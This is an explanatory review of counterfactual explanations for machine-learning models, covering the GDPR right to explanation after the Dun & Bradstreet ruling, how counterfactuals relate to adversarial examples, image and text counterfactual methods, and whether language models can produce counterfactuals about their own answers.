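The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

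The court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons.

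The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it supports the argument by Wachter and colleagues that such explanations suit the GDPR. But the wording presents it as one suitable form of explanation, not a general duty. People must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and a counterfactual that mentions only income may leave out most of that.

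The quoted wording refers to a different result, so an altered record that leaves the decision unchanged would not fit it. The wording does not require the smallest change, the fewest changes or a change that the person could make. A counterfactual computed on an approximation, as in LARR, would also need checking against the system that made the decision, because the two can give different results. According to the referring court in the Austrian case, the information that the customer received gave her a very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

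Credit decisions often involve two companies, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. In *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the law firm Arthur Cox explains that an earlier ruling, on the credit agency SCHUFA, covers scores on which another company "draws strongly" when it decides about a contract. A counterfactual explanation of such a decision has to use the second company's threshold, or it may describe a higher score that would still have led to a refusal.

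Companies may object that explanations reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben notes that explanations can disclose enough about a model to help an attacker. In the two-feature linear example, two points on the boundary are enough to draw all of it. The court did not accept secrecy as a general reason to refuse access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's right to know.

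## Whether a counterfactual is an adversarial example under another name

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they noticed that attacks such as DeepFool already computed them, and they called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Researchers have since disagreed about what separates the two. If there is no difference, someone who asks for an explanation may receive an input that merely exploits a mistake in the model.

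### Distance, realism and meaning

Wachter and colleagues saw two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Attacks usually change many features slightly, whereas an explanation is easier to understand if it changes only a few. Attacked images also seem to lie just outside the set of real images, so they do not describe a "possible world" in the sense Lewis's account of counterfactuals requires. They therefore thought counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain image models.

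However, their own tabular examples had the same faults. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which was coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search suggested a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and −1.6 for one who had 3.7. Once they adjusted the distance for how widely each feature varies, these suggestions became 2.9 and 3.5. The unsuitable distance had produced impossible records, but nobody would call them attacks. Distance and realism therefore separate good counterfactuals from poor ones, rather than counterfactuals from adversarial examples.

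Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reached a similar conclusion. They point to an attack that changes a single pixel, which is as sparse as a change can be but explains nothing. They also note that some adversarial images still fool a network after someone prints and photographs them, so such images can exist in the world. But this doesn't show that they resemble the images a model learned from, which was the more serious part of the objection.

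Browne and Swift treat adversarial examples and counterfactuals as formally equivalent, defining each as the closest input to the original that the model gives a chosen new label. The two differ in what their features mean to people. People understand what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to them, and anything they would accept as a reason is spread over many pixels. Browne and Swift suggest that a counterfactual could explain an image model if it referred to the network's internal values instead. In their hypothetical example, a network labels an image "building" but would have labelled it "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This works only if the neurons have clear meanings, and many do not. Researchers found one, for example, that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

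A list of pixel changes is a useless explanation because individual pixels mean little to people, but whether the changed features are meaningful does not separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. In Freiesleben's toy example, an applicant gets a loan by falsely claiming to have two more pets, which is an attack even though the number of pets is a feature people understand. Conversely, a picture of a 6 with its lower-left stroke altered so that the model classifies it as a 5 is easy to understand, even though it consists of pixels.

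Other researchers distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by purpose, since an attacker hides the changes to an input and an explanation shows them. Freiesleben replies that the same altered input can serve both purposes, and that a definition should not depend on who is using the input. He proposes two other differences. The model must mislabel an adversarial example, but not necessarily a counterfactual. A counterfactual must also be the closest input with a different label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker.

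In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) adopt the misclassification criterion but also require a counterfactual to be a realistic example of the new class. The table applies three of these definitions to two altered digits, assuming that each is the closest input with its new label.

| Definition | Speckled 3 that the model labels 7 | 3 redrawn as a 5, which the model labels 5 |
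|---|---|---|
| Browne and Swift | Both | Both |
| Freiesleben | Both | Counterfactual only |
| Väth and colleagues | Adversarial example only | Counterfactual only |

The strictest definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing the true label. Väth and colleagues substitute other classifiers for a labelling oracle and acknowledge that this is imperfect. Those classifiers were trained on the same dataset, so they may make the same mistake they are supposed to detect.

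### The perfect-classifier argument

Freiesleben's main argument against treating the two as identical runs as follows:

1. Imagine a model that gives every input its true label, if the input has one.
2. The model uses more than one label, so for any image we can search for the closest image with a different label. That image is a counterfactual.
3. An altered input is an adversarial example only if the model's label for it differs from its true label.
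4. By the first premise, this model has no such inputs.
5. The model therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts are different.

For example, the counterfactual for an image of a 3 might be a similar-looking 9. The model labels the 9 correctly, so the counterfactual does not fool it.

The most disputable premise is that an adversarial example must be mislabelled. Under the prediction-change condition, the 9 is a successful attack on the 3, and a perfect classifier has as many adversarial examples as any other. Browne and Swift's formal definition uses this kind of condition. But they also describe adversarial examples as inputs that make a network "confidently misclassify", and a network that classifies a 9 as a 9 has not misclassified anything. Their formula omits the misclassification that their description includes, so the premise is sound even by their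 account.

The first premise does not cover inputs without a true label. A perfect digit classifier still has to label every smudge, and the closest input that it labels 9 may be a smudge, so even a perfect classifier can have useless counterfactuals. This does not make the identity claim true, because a smudge with no true label is not an adversarial example either.

The argument also leaves open how often the two coincide on real models. Freiesleben expects this to be common for image classifiers. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes are usually far apart, but the model has to label everything in between. The closest input with another label is therefore likely to be one the model never learned to classify. He expects fewer adversarial examples among counterfactuals for tabular data, because the features are fewer and more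 simply related, and because the search methods often stay close to real data. This is plausible, but he did not measure it, and measuring it for loans would require knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

In his pets example, he presents the false form as an adversarial example because it tricks the lender. By his own definition, however, it is one only if the applicant would default. If she would repay, the original refusal was the mistake, and her lie leads the model to the correct label even though it deceives the lender.

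Freiesleben recognises that true labels can be hard to get or unknown, and suggests using knowledge of causes instead. A tester would start with a correctly labelled applicant and change only features that don't affect repayment, such as pet ownership. The true label would stay the same, so any change in the model's label would be an error. This works only if the tester knows what causes repayment. Freiesleben concedes that causes may be the wrong way to describe pixels.

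### The closeness condition

Freiesleben considers closeness the less important of his two differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but he includes it because a more distant counterfactual can mislead people about the reasons for a decision. Suppose a woman would have received a loan with a higher salary, and a counterfactual changes both her salary and her gender. The altered record is valid, but it makes her gender look like a cause of the refusal when it was not. The closest counterfactual would leave her gender unchanged.

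This explanation includes an unnecessary change. A weaker rule would catch it by requiring that the model refuse the loan again if we undo any one of the stated changes. "A higher salary and a different gender" fails because the model still grants the loan when we undo the change of gender. If earning more or borrowing less would each have been enough, both suggestions pass, although usually only one of them can be the closest.

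Requiring the closest input would exclude most of the methods in the previous section. DiCE produces several suggestions, and only those tied for closest would count. C-CHVAE and FACE can return more distant inputs so that the suggestions resemble real records, and Proplace can do the same so that they remain valid if the model changes slightly. One could redefine distance so that implausible records count as far away, but with enough freedom to choose the distance, the requirement excludes very little. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought that several varied counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one. Freiesleben accepts that more distant inputs can provide relevant explanations, but does not count them as counterfactuals in the strict sense.

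A closest counterfactual may not exist. The earlier applicant has a score of −5 under a model with weights (3, 4), and the lender requires a score above 0, so she is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If her features can take any value, changes of 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001 straight toward the boundary all get her the loan, but a change of exactly 1 only brings her score to 0, and the lender refuses the loan. For every successful change there is a shorter one that also succeeds, so none is the shortest.

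Freiesleben states that a counterfactual always exists if the model gives any input a different label. That is true if, for example, all features are whole numbers, but not in this case, where the boundary belongs to the original class. A small tolerance would fix this, such as accepting any change at most 1% longer than the distance to the boundary. But then a counterfactual, like an adversarial example, only has to be close enough to the original input, and the two differ only in how close they must be.

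Without the closeness condition, the true label distinguishes the two concepts, and neither contains the other. Freiesleben can describe adversarial examples as a special case of counterfactuals, though more distant ones, only because his definition requires the model's label to change. This excludes invariance adversarial examples.

### When an attack and an explanation reach the same point

Two different concepts can still apply to the same input, and for a linear score it is possible to show when the searches coincide. With squared distance and squared error, the method of Wachter and colleagues changes the input by δ = λmw / (1 + λ‖w‖²), where λ is the weight on the loss, w the model's weights and m the missing score. Dividing the top and bottom by λ gives

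δ = mw / (1/λ + ‖w‖²)

As λ grows, the distance term loses all its weight relative to the loss. The fraction 1/λ then shrinks to zero, and the change approaches

δ = mw / ‖w‖²

If the target score is 0, the missing score m is −f(x), and this is exactly the step that DeepFool takes to the boundary.

With two classes and no required margin for the new label, the Carlini–Wagner attack instead minimises ‖δ‖² + c · max(0, −2f(x + δ)), where c is the weight on the loss. While the score is below 0, setting the derivative to zero gives δ = cw, so the direction is the same as before and c sets the distance. For the applicant with a score of −5, c = 0.1 gives a change of (0.3, 0.4) and a score of −2.5, while c = 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.8), which reaches the same point on the boundary as the other two methods. Increasing c further doesn't change the result, because the loss is zero beyond the boundary and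 moving further only adds distance.

The explanation method matches the attacks only in the limit, as the weight on the loss goes to infinity, because at every finite weight it falls short of the target. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who compared the three methods, give a finite setting at which the match is exact, but their own solution contradicts this. The point the methods share in the limit also lies on the boundary, where this lender still refuses, so it has to move slightly further to be a valid counterfactual or a successful attack.

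Pawelczyk and colleagues treated a neural network's score as linear near each input and derived upper limits on the distance between a counterfactual and an adversarial example for that input. The limits are tighter for inputs closer to the decision boundary, and none of the measured distances exceeded them. They also compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with the natural adversarial examples attack. Both search among the latent codes of a generative model, and they minimise the same quantity if they use the same generative model and no features are held fixed.

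The experiments covered predictions about income (the Adult dataset), bail (COMPAS) and credit. For each person, the researchers ranked the features by how each method had changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average correlations for neural networks on two of the datasets.

| Attack | Wachter, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult | Wachter, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS |
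|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

An attack and an explanation method return the most similar results when they search in the same way, for example when both use gradients or both use a generative model. A method's search procedure predicts what it will return much better than its intended purpose does.

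However, the set-up favoured agreement. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave every method the same straight-line distance and let them change any feature, including age and sex. C-CHVAE and the natural attack also used the same trained generative network, so correlations near 1 are unsurprising. These choices make the comparison fair, but they exclude the sparse distances and fixed features that explanation methods often use in practice. A rank correlation also does not measure how large the changes are.

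The experiments did not compare the altered records with true labels, so they cannot show how many counterfactuals were adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation. The decision maker cannot tell from the record alone, because a real pay rise and an invented one look the same there.

### Unjustified counterfactuals

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and approves applicants who earn £45,000 or more. Through a quirk of its training, it also approves those who earn between £31,000 and £31,500, a range with nobody in the training data. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the closest valid counterfactual is an income of £31,000. One could say that this is a bad explanation, or that it accurately describes how a bad model behaves.

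Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) take the first view in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They argue that an explanation should rest on what the model learned from data, and call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly labelled training example and the model gives every point on the path the same label. The income of £31,000 is unjustified because any path from there to a past borrower on £50,000 passes through incomes at which the model refuses the loan.

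To look for unjustified counterfactuals, they developed a test for data with few features:

1. Find the closest training example of another class that the model labels correctly, and draw a ball around the original input that just reaches it.
2. Generate many random points in the ball and keep those to which the model gives that other label.
3. Link points that lie close together, so that chains of points stand in for continuous paths.
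4. Extend the search outward to further training examples, until each group of points either connects to one or stops growing.

Groups that never connect are unjustified. In one demonstration, a model made of three small decision trees classified 98% of its test data correctly, yet the test found a small region near one input where the label changed without any training examples of the new class. Laugel and colleagues found that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was high on several real datasets, and that most explanation methods did not distinguish them from justified ones.

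Justification does not always rule out adversarial examples, because the definition requires only that the model's label stay the same along the path, and the path can pass through unrealistic inputs. The speckled 3 that a model labels 7 may be connected to a genuine 7 through many other strange images that the model also labels 7, in which case it would count as justified.

They give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous. This is a good objection if the doctor wants to learn about the disease, but a weaker one if someone wants to know how the tool behaves. The statement "had you earned £31,000, you would have received the loan" is true and shows that the lender accepts people on £31,000 but refuses people on £40,000. An applicant could use that to contest the decision, and a developer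 to repair the model. Reporting only £45,000 would make the model look more sensible than it is.

The true statement can still mislead an applicant. If she concludes that the lender wants a slightly higher income and returns with £32,000, the lender will refuse her again. A lender that knows about the quirk should tell her about both thresholds and fix the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

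Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish two properties that people in this dispute tend to confuse. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real inputs of the new class. It is faithful if it resembles what the model has learned to associate with that class. Both require more than validity. A digit altered just enough to get the label 7 is valid, but it may not resemble real 7s or what the model has learned to associate with 7s.

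A plausible counterfactual can hide a classifier's flaws. A search restricted to realistic digits will turn a 3 into a convincing 7, even if the same classifier would also have labelled a speckled 3 as a 7. The result reflects the generative model used to make the digits realistic as much as it reflects the classifier. An earlier method by Altmeyer and colleagues, called ECCCo, searches for faithful counterfactuals instead. These look plausible only if the classifier has learned what the class looks like, so an implausible result is evidence about the classifier.

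This suggests improving the model rather than filtering its explanations. Altmeyer and colleagues do so in counterfactual training, which generates counterfactuals while the network is still learning. In each round, the program picks some training inputs, chooses a new class for each at random and searches for a counterfactual by following the gradient. It uses the results in two ways:

- If a search reaches the new class, the training lowers the network's score for the counterfactual and raises its score for a real example of that class. The two effects gradually balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real data.
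- From the earlier steps of each search, the program takes the most strongly altered input whose features have all changed by less than a set budget. The network learns to give this input its original label, as in adversarial training.

The second use depends on a different definition of an adversarial example than Freiesleben's. Altmeyer and colleagues define one by the size of the perturbation and do not check whether the model mislabels the input. Like other norm-ball methods, theirs assumes that changes this small preserve the true label.

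They measured implausibility as the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of its class. The table compares their method with ordinary training on the five non-synthetic datasets. The last two columns show the share of searches that reached the requested class.

| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
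| Adult | 0.2% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |

These gains are modest. The reduction of up to 90% in the paper's summary comes from a different measure on a synthetic dataset of concentric circles. The implausibility figures also cover only valid counterfactuals, so where validity fell, they may compare different sets of people. On the credit card data, the improvement could partly come from excluding the 28% of cases in which the search failed.

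Counterfactual training also made the networks much more robust than ordinary training did, under both the one-step attack and 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed about the same on most datasets, though it fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit. The comparison was with undefended networks. The tests did not include AutoAttack or attacks designed for this defence, so the true robustness may be lower.

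The method includes a form of adversarial training, so some gain in robustness was to be expected. But robustness also improved when Altmeyer and colleagues left that part out and trained only on the comparison between counterfactuals and real examples, which is more informative. Teaching a network to give implausible inputs lower scores seems to remove some of the errors that attacks exploit. This fits the perfect-classifier argument, because as a model makes fewer errors near real inputs, fewer of its counterfactuals can be adversarial examples.

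Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the lower validity is not a defect, because the training removes implausible counterfactuals that require only small changes, and a longer search could find more of the valid ones that remain. That is a reasonable account of the model, but an applicant whose search fails still gets no explanation. Applicants who do get one may have to make larger changes. When the researchers kept age fixed in the credit card data, valid counterfactuals were 18% further from the original records than under ordinary training, although on Give Me Some Credit they were 66% closer.

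## Counterfactual explanations for images and text

Following the gradient of an ordinary image classifier to find a counterfactual usually produces an adversarial example, in which the label changes but the picture looks the same or slightly noisy. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, object that such a change gives the user no real feedback. The image is a valid counterfactual, but it doesn't show people what the classifier responded to.

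The two main remedies are to take the gradient from an adversarially trained classifier and to use a generative model to restrict the search to realistic images.

### Gradients from a robust classifier

An attack on an adversarially trained network usually makes changes that people can recognise, and SVCE uses this to produce counterfactuals. Like a targeted attack, it searches within a set distance of the photograph for the image with the highest score for the requested class, and visible features of that class appear in the result. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) reports that SVCE often needed a large distance to reach 90% confidence, and that the images then tended to look unrealistic.

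The main objection is that few people use robust classifiers, because they are less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Väth and colleagues list an accuracy of 57.9% for the robust network that Augustin's team used and 87.8% for ConvNeXt, an ordinary network. A counterfactual for the robust network does not explain ConvNeXt. One can run the altered image through ConvNeXt to check whether its label changes too. Even if the label changes, other features may affect it more, and a search guided by the robust network could miss them.

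### Search with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, and because it learned from real images, the result usually looks like one. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced this approach to counterfactuals with a method called DiME:

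1. Add noise to the photograph until the fine details disappear but the rough layout remains.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove all the noise, which gives a clean version.
3. Calculate how the clean version should change to raise the classifier's score for the new class while staying close to the original.
4. Go back to the noisy image, remove a little noise and shift the image in that direction.
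5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left. If the label has not changed, start again with more weight on the classifier.

DiME needs a clean version of each noisy image because ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images, and their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. In a small test on photographs of faces, DiME changed the label 97.9% of the time, but only 19.7% of the time when it took the gradient from the noisy image. Using clean versions brings the total to about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model for each explanation.

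These tests covered simple attributes, such as whether a person is smiling. On ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues found that using a diffusion model was not enough to ensure a visible change. When they tried to turn a ladybird into a weevil with the gradient of Swin, an ordinary network, Swin classified the picture as a weevil with 99% confidence although it had hardly changed.

Their own method, DVCE, therefore also uses a robust classifier. At each step, it calculates the gradients of both the robust classifier and the classifier it is explaining. If the angle between them is at most 30°, it follows the robust classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it first turns that gradient toward the other one until they are 30° apart.

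A small step at 30° to the classifier's gradient still raises the classifier's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate (cos 30°). But the step also has a component perpendicular to the gradient, half as long as the step itself (sin 30°), which barely changes the score. The robust classifier determines the direction of this component, so the visible features in the picture may come from the robust classifier.

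Väth and colleagues found evidence of this with an untrained network, whose gradients carry no information about the classes. The untrained network never assigned the requested label to an altered image, but five trained classifiers assigned it to between 14% and 23% of the images. Without the robust classifier's gradient, the range fell to 0% to 4%, so the robust classifier had supplied most of the features that the other classifiers detected.

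ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't need a robust classifier. It runs PGD without a budget, but puts a filter in front of the classifier during the search. The filter adds a little noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. This also erases faint patterns, so the attack can succeed only through changes that survive the filter. ACE then keeps the regions that changed most, restores the rest of the original image and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. The tester still has to run the finished image through the classifier without the filter, because the label may change only when the filter is in place.

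ACE changed the label of at least 95% of face images. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, it succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair and the distance measure. Zebras and sorrel horses were the hardest pair. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier also relies on the animal's surroundings, which an edit to the animal leaves unchanged.

Later methods try to confine the edit to the region that matters. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) locates that region with existing visual explanation tools, then combines an attack on the classifier with a diffusion model. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) chooses the region where the classifier's score is most sensitive to the pixels. It keeps the noise at one level, predicts the clean image in a single step, and stops once the classifier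 is 85% confident in the new class. It produced 1,000 explanations in about six minutes, three times as fast as the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

### What the generator adds

A diffusion model may add features that the classifier does not use. Suppose smiling people in the diffusion model's training data often have narrowed eyes. The model may then narrow a person's eyes whenever it adds a smile, even if the classifier responds only to the mouth. The viewer would wrongly conclude that the eyes affect the classification.

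Jeanneret and colleagues measured part of this effect by running DiME without the classifier's gradient. Adding and removing noise alone changed the label of 8.6% of the faces. Most label changes therefore depended on the gradient, but this does not show which edits to each picture affected the classifier's output.

Photographs that no generator has altered provide better evidence. In ACE's counterfactuals, Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that faces often gained a frown when the label changed from "young" to "old", and high cheekbones or red cheeks when it changed to "smiling". They then photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier labelled the frowning face "old" and the other "young". It also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as "smiling", and red make-up raised its confidence. These few photographs show that the classifier itself responds to such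 features.

A realistic-looking image can also exploit a quirk of the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's score has small irregularities even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change tends to find them. They prefer an ugly image that correctly shows what the classifier uses to an attractive one that doesn't. For example, if a classifier stops labelling a person blond when a beard appears, the explanation should show the beard.

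One method trains a second network to imitate the classifier with a smoother score, then follows that network's gradient until the original classifier's output changes. Checking the original classifier's output keeps the counterfactual valid, even though the second network determines the direction of the search. Smoothing helps a user who wants to understand the classifier's general behavior, but it would be a poor choice for a security tester, who needs to find irregularities in that behavior.

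Other methods tie the search more closely to the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) works with the classifier's internal values instead of pixels. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of concepts that people can understand and switch on or off. This avoids the mismatch between a classifier and a separate generator, but it suits new systems better than classifiers already in use.

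### Scores for closeness and realism

For images, the validity rate is usually called the flip rate. Researchers often measure closeness with LPIPS, which compares the internal values a network computes for patches of the original and altered images, or with a face-recognition network's measure of how similar two faces are. They usually measure realism with FID, which compares the internal values for a whole collection of altered images with those for real ones. A lower FID is better.

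FID favours methods that change very little, because the altered images keep most of the original photographs' pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues reduce this bias by comparing the altered images with real photographs other than their originals. For age on high-resolution faces, one version of ACE beat DiME on the usual score (16.4 to 18.7) but lost on the corrected one (28.2 to 27.8).

Zeng and colleagues give results for adding or removing a smile on standard face photographs:

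| Method | Flip rate | FID | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0.73 |
| ACE (2023) | 97.6% | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 100% | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| FiRe (2026) | 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Flip rates this high no longer separate the methods, and none of these scores shows whether a person would see a smile.

Some studies also count how many other attributes changed, such as hair colour, and treat fewer as better. But if a classifier relies on a correlated attribute, a good explanation should change that too. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore compare the correlations among the changes with those in the dataset's labels. By the simple count, DiME did clearly better than the earlier method DiVE, with 3.72 changed attributes to 4.63. By the new measure they were almost level, at 2.30 and 2.36. However, a generator that has learned the dataset's correlations can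 score well on the new measure even if the classifier ignores them.

### Other classifiers as a stand-in for the oracle

Väth and colleagues used other classifiers in place of a labelling oracle to check whether an altered image really shows the new class. They ran DVCE on seven networks, using 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes and a closely related target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah. Five of the networks then each labelled the images made for the other networks. The table covers six of the networks, with and without the robust classifier's gradient, and its ranges show the lowest and highest figures among the labelling networks.

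| Network explained | Flip rate | Target label from stand-ins | Flip rate, no robust gradient | Target label from stand-ins, no robust gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

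The two checks can disagree in either direction. ConvNeXt assigned the target label to 95% of its images, but one stand-in assigned it to only 28% of them. The untrained network never assigned the target label to its images, but the stand-ins sometimes did. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that doesn't change the explained classifier's label. This removes the invalid counterfactuals but leaves those that only the explained classifier assigns to the new class.

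They conclude that the method mostly produced adversarial examples for the ordinary networks. This is probably right for the images made without the robust gradient, where agreement was very low. The other figures are harder to interpret, because the stand-ins also make mistakes. AlexNet labels only 63.3% of real ImageNet photographs correctly. An image that shows no clear class would also fail the test. ConvNeXt and Swin agreed with each other more than with the other stand-ins, which could mean that they share correct features or errors. Testing the stand-ins on real photographs of the target classes would give a baseline, and people could label a sample of the altered images.

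Like ECCCo's implausible digits, low agreement may accurately show that the classifier relies on features that do not define the class, so it is not necessarily a fault in the explanation method.

The results also depend on the target class. When Väth and colleagues chose distant targets, such as "volcano" for a photograph of a cheetah, ConvNeXt's flip rate fell from 95% to 72%, and the stand-ins gave the target label much less often. People are unlikely to ask why a cheetah wasn't classified as a volcano, so these failures matter less than failures on similar classes.

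Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge images from three methods: DVCE, SVCE and Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method they adapted for the comparison.

| | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful change | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic image | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle change | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

People called Blended Diffusion's images realistic most often, but these images had the fewest meaningful changes. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call an image realistic even if it did not show the requested class. SVCE works only with a robust classifier, so the comparison used one and therefore did not test DVCE's method of combining two gradients. It also did not test whether the images helped people predict what the classifier would do.

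### Edits that change a text classifier's label

The usual search for a text counterfactual swaps words, such as "terrible" for "great", and checks after each swap whether the label has changed. It resembles TextFooler's search but doesn't require the meaning to stay the same. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, describe this approach and another in which a separate language model proposes the edits.

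Counterfactual explanations for text avoid the problem of invisible changes because a reader can see every changed word. But an editing model can introduce the same bias as an image generator, since it tends to propose edits that make sense to people, such as reversing a reviewer's opinion. If the classifier treats the word "horror" as criticism, the editor may never propose removing only that word, and the explanation would then miss the classifier's reliance on it.

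### Language models' counterfactuals about themselves

A language model can also write a counterfactual for its own answer. Testing one takes three steps:

1. Ask the model a question about an input and record its answer.
2. Ask it to edit the input so that its answer would have been different.
3. Give it the edited input in a new conversation and compare the answers.

The new conversation matters because the old one contains the first answer and the request to change it, and either could influence the model's reply.

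*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's first answer is wrong. The question is whether "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field, and the model says yes. The model then changes "animal" to "cat", and in a new conversation it says no. The correct answer is no in both cases, so this valid counterfactual also corrects the model's error.

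Mayne and colleagues wanted to know both whether such edits work and whether they are larger than necessary. They used small tables in which they could ask a model about every possible record. One covered 1,600 houses, with every combination of 20 floor areas, five numbers of bedrooms, four of bathrooms and four of floors. The model had to say whether each house cost more than $1.5 million. Its answers showed exactly where its decision boundary lay, so the researchers could find the closest valid counterfactual for each house and calculate

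excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the closest valid counterfactual

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range, then averaging over the features. The floor areas span 9,500 square feet and there are four features, so adding 2,000 square feet to a house gives a distance of about 0.053. If adding 500 square feet, a distance of about 0.013, would have been enough, the excess distance is about 0.04.

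The models first received a request for any edit that would change their answer, and then a separate request for the smallest such edit. The table gives the house-price results for five of the seven models. Excess distance is measured only for valid edits.

| Model | Valid, any edit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
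| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 77.5% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |

Without a limit on the size of the change, most models made changes so large that they were almost certain to work. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it set every feature to the maximum allowed in 46% of cases. Such an edit is valid but gives little information about where the boundary is. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually stopped short of the boundary, like the gradient search that left the loan applicant on £43,500. The few valid edits were small, probably because many of those houses were already close to the boundary.

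The other two datasets, on income and heart disease, showed the same pattern. Asking for the smallest edit lowered average validity on the income data from 97% to 36%. Even then, no model found the closest valid counterfactual for more than 32% of the records in any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. A likely one is that the models could not predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to, and it often discussed the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Difficulty with the distance formula is a less likely cause. It could explain some failures, but o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test. Unstable answers were not the main problem, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, where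 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

A developer could have software try many edits in new conversations and keep the smallest one that changes the model's output. This search would produce a checked counterfactual without requiring the model to predict its own behaviour.

Kalyvas and colleagues report much better results for ordinary text. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence implies another. All prompts asked for minimal edits. Flip rates ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 96.5% for one with 8 billion parameters, both on film reviews. Across the study, each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher.

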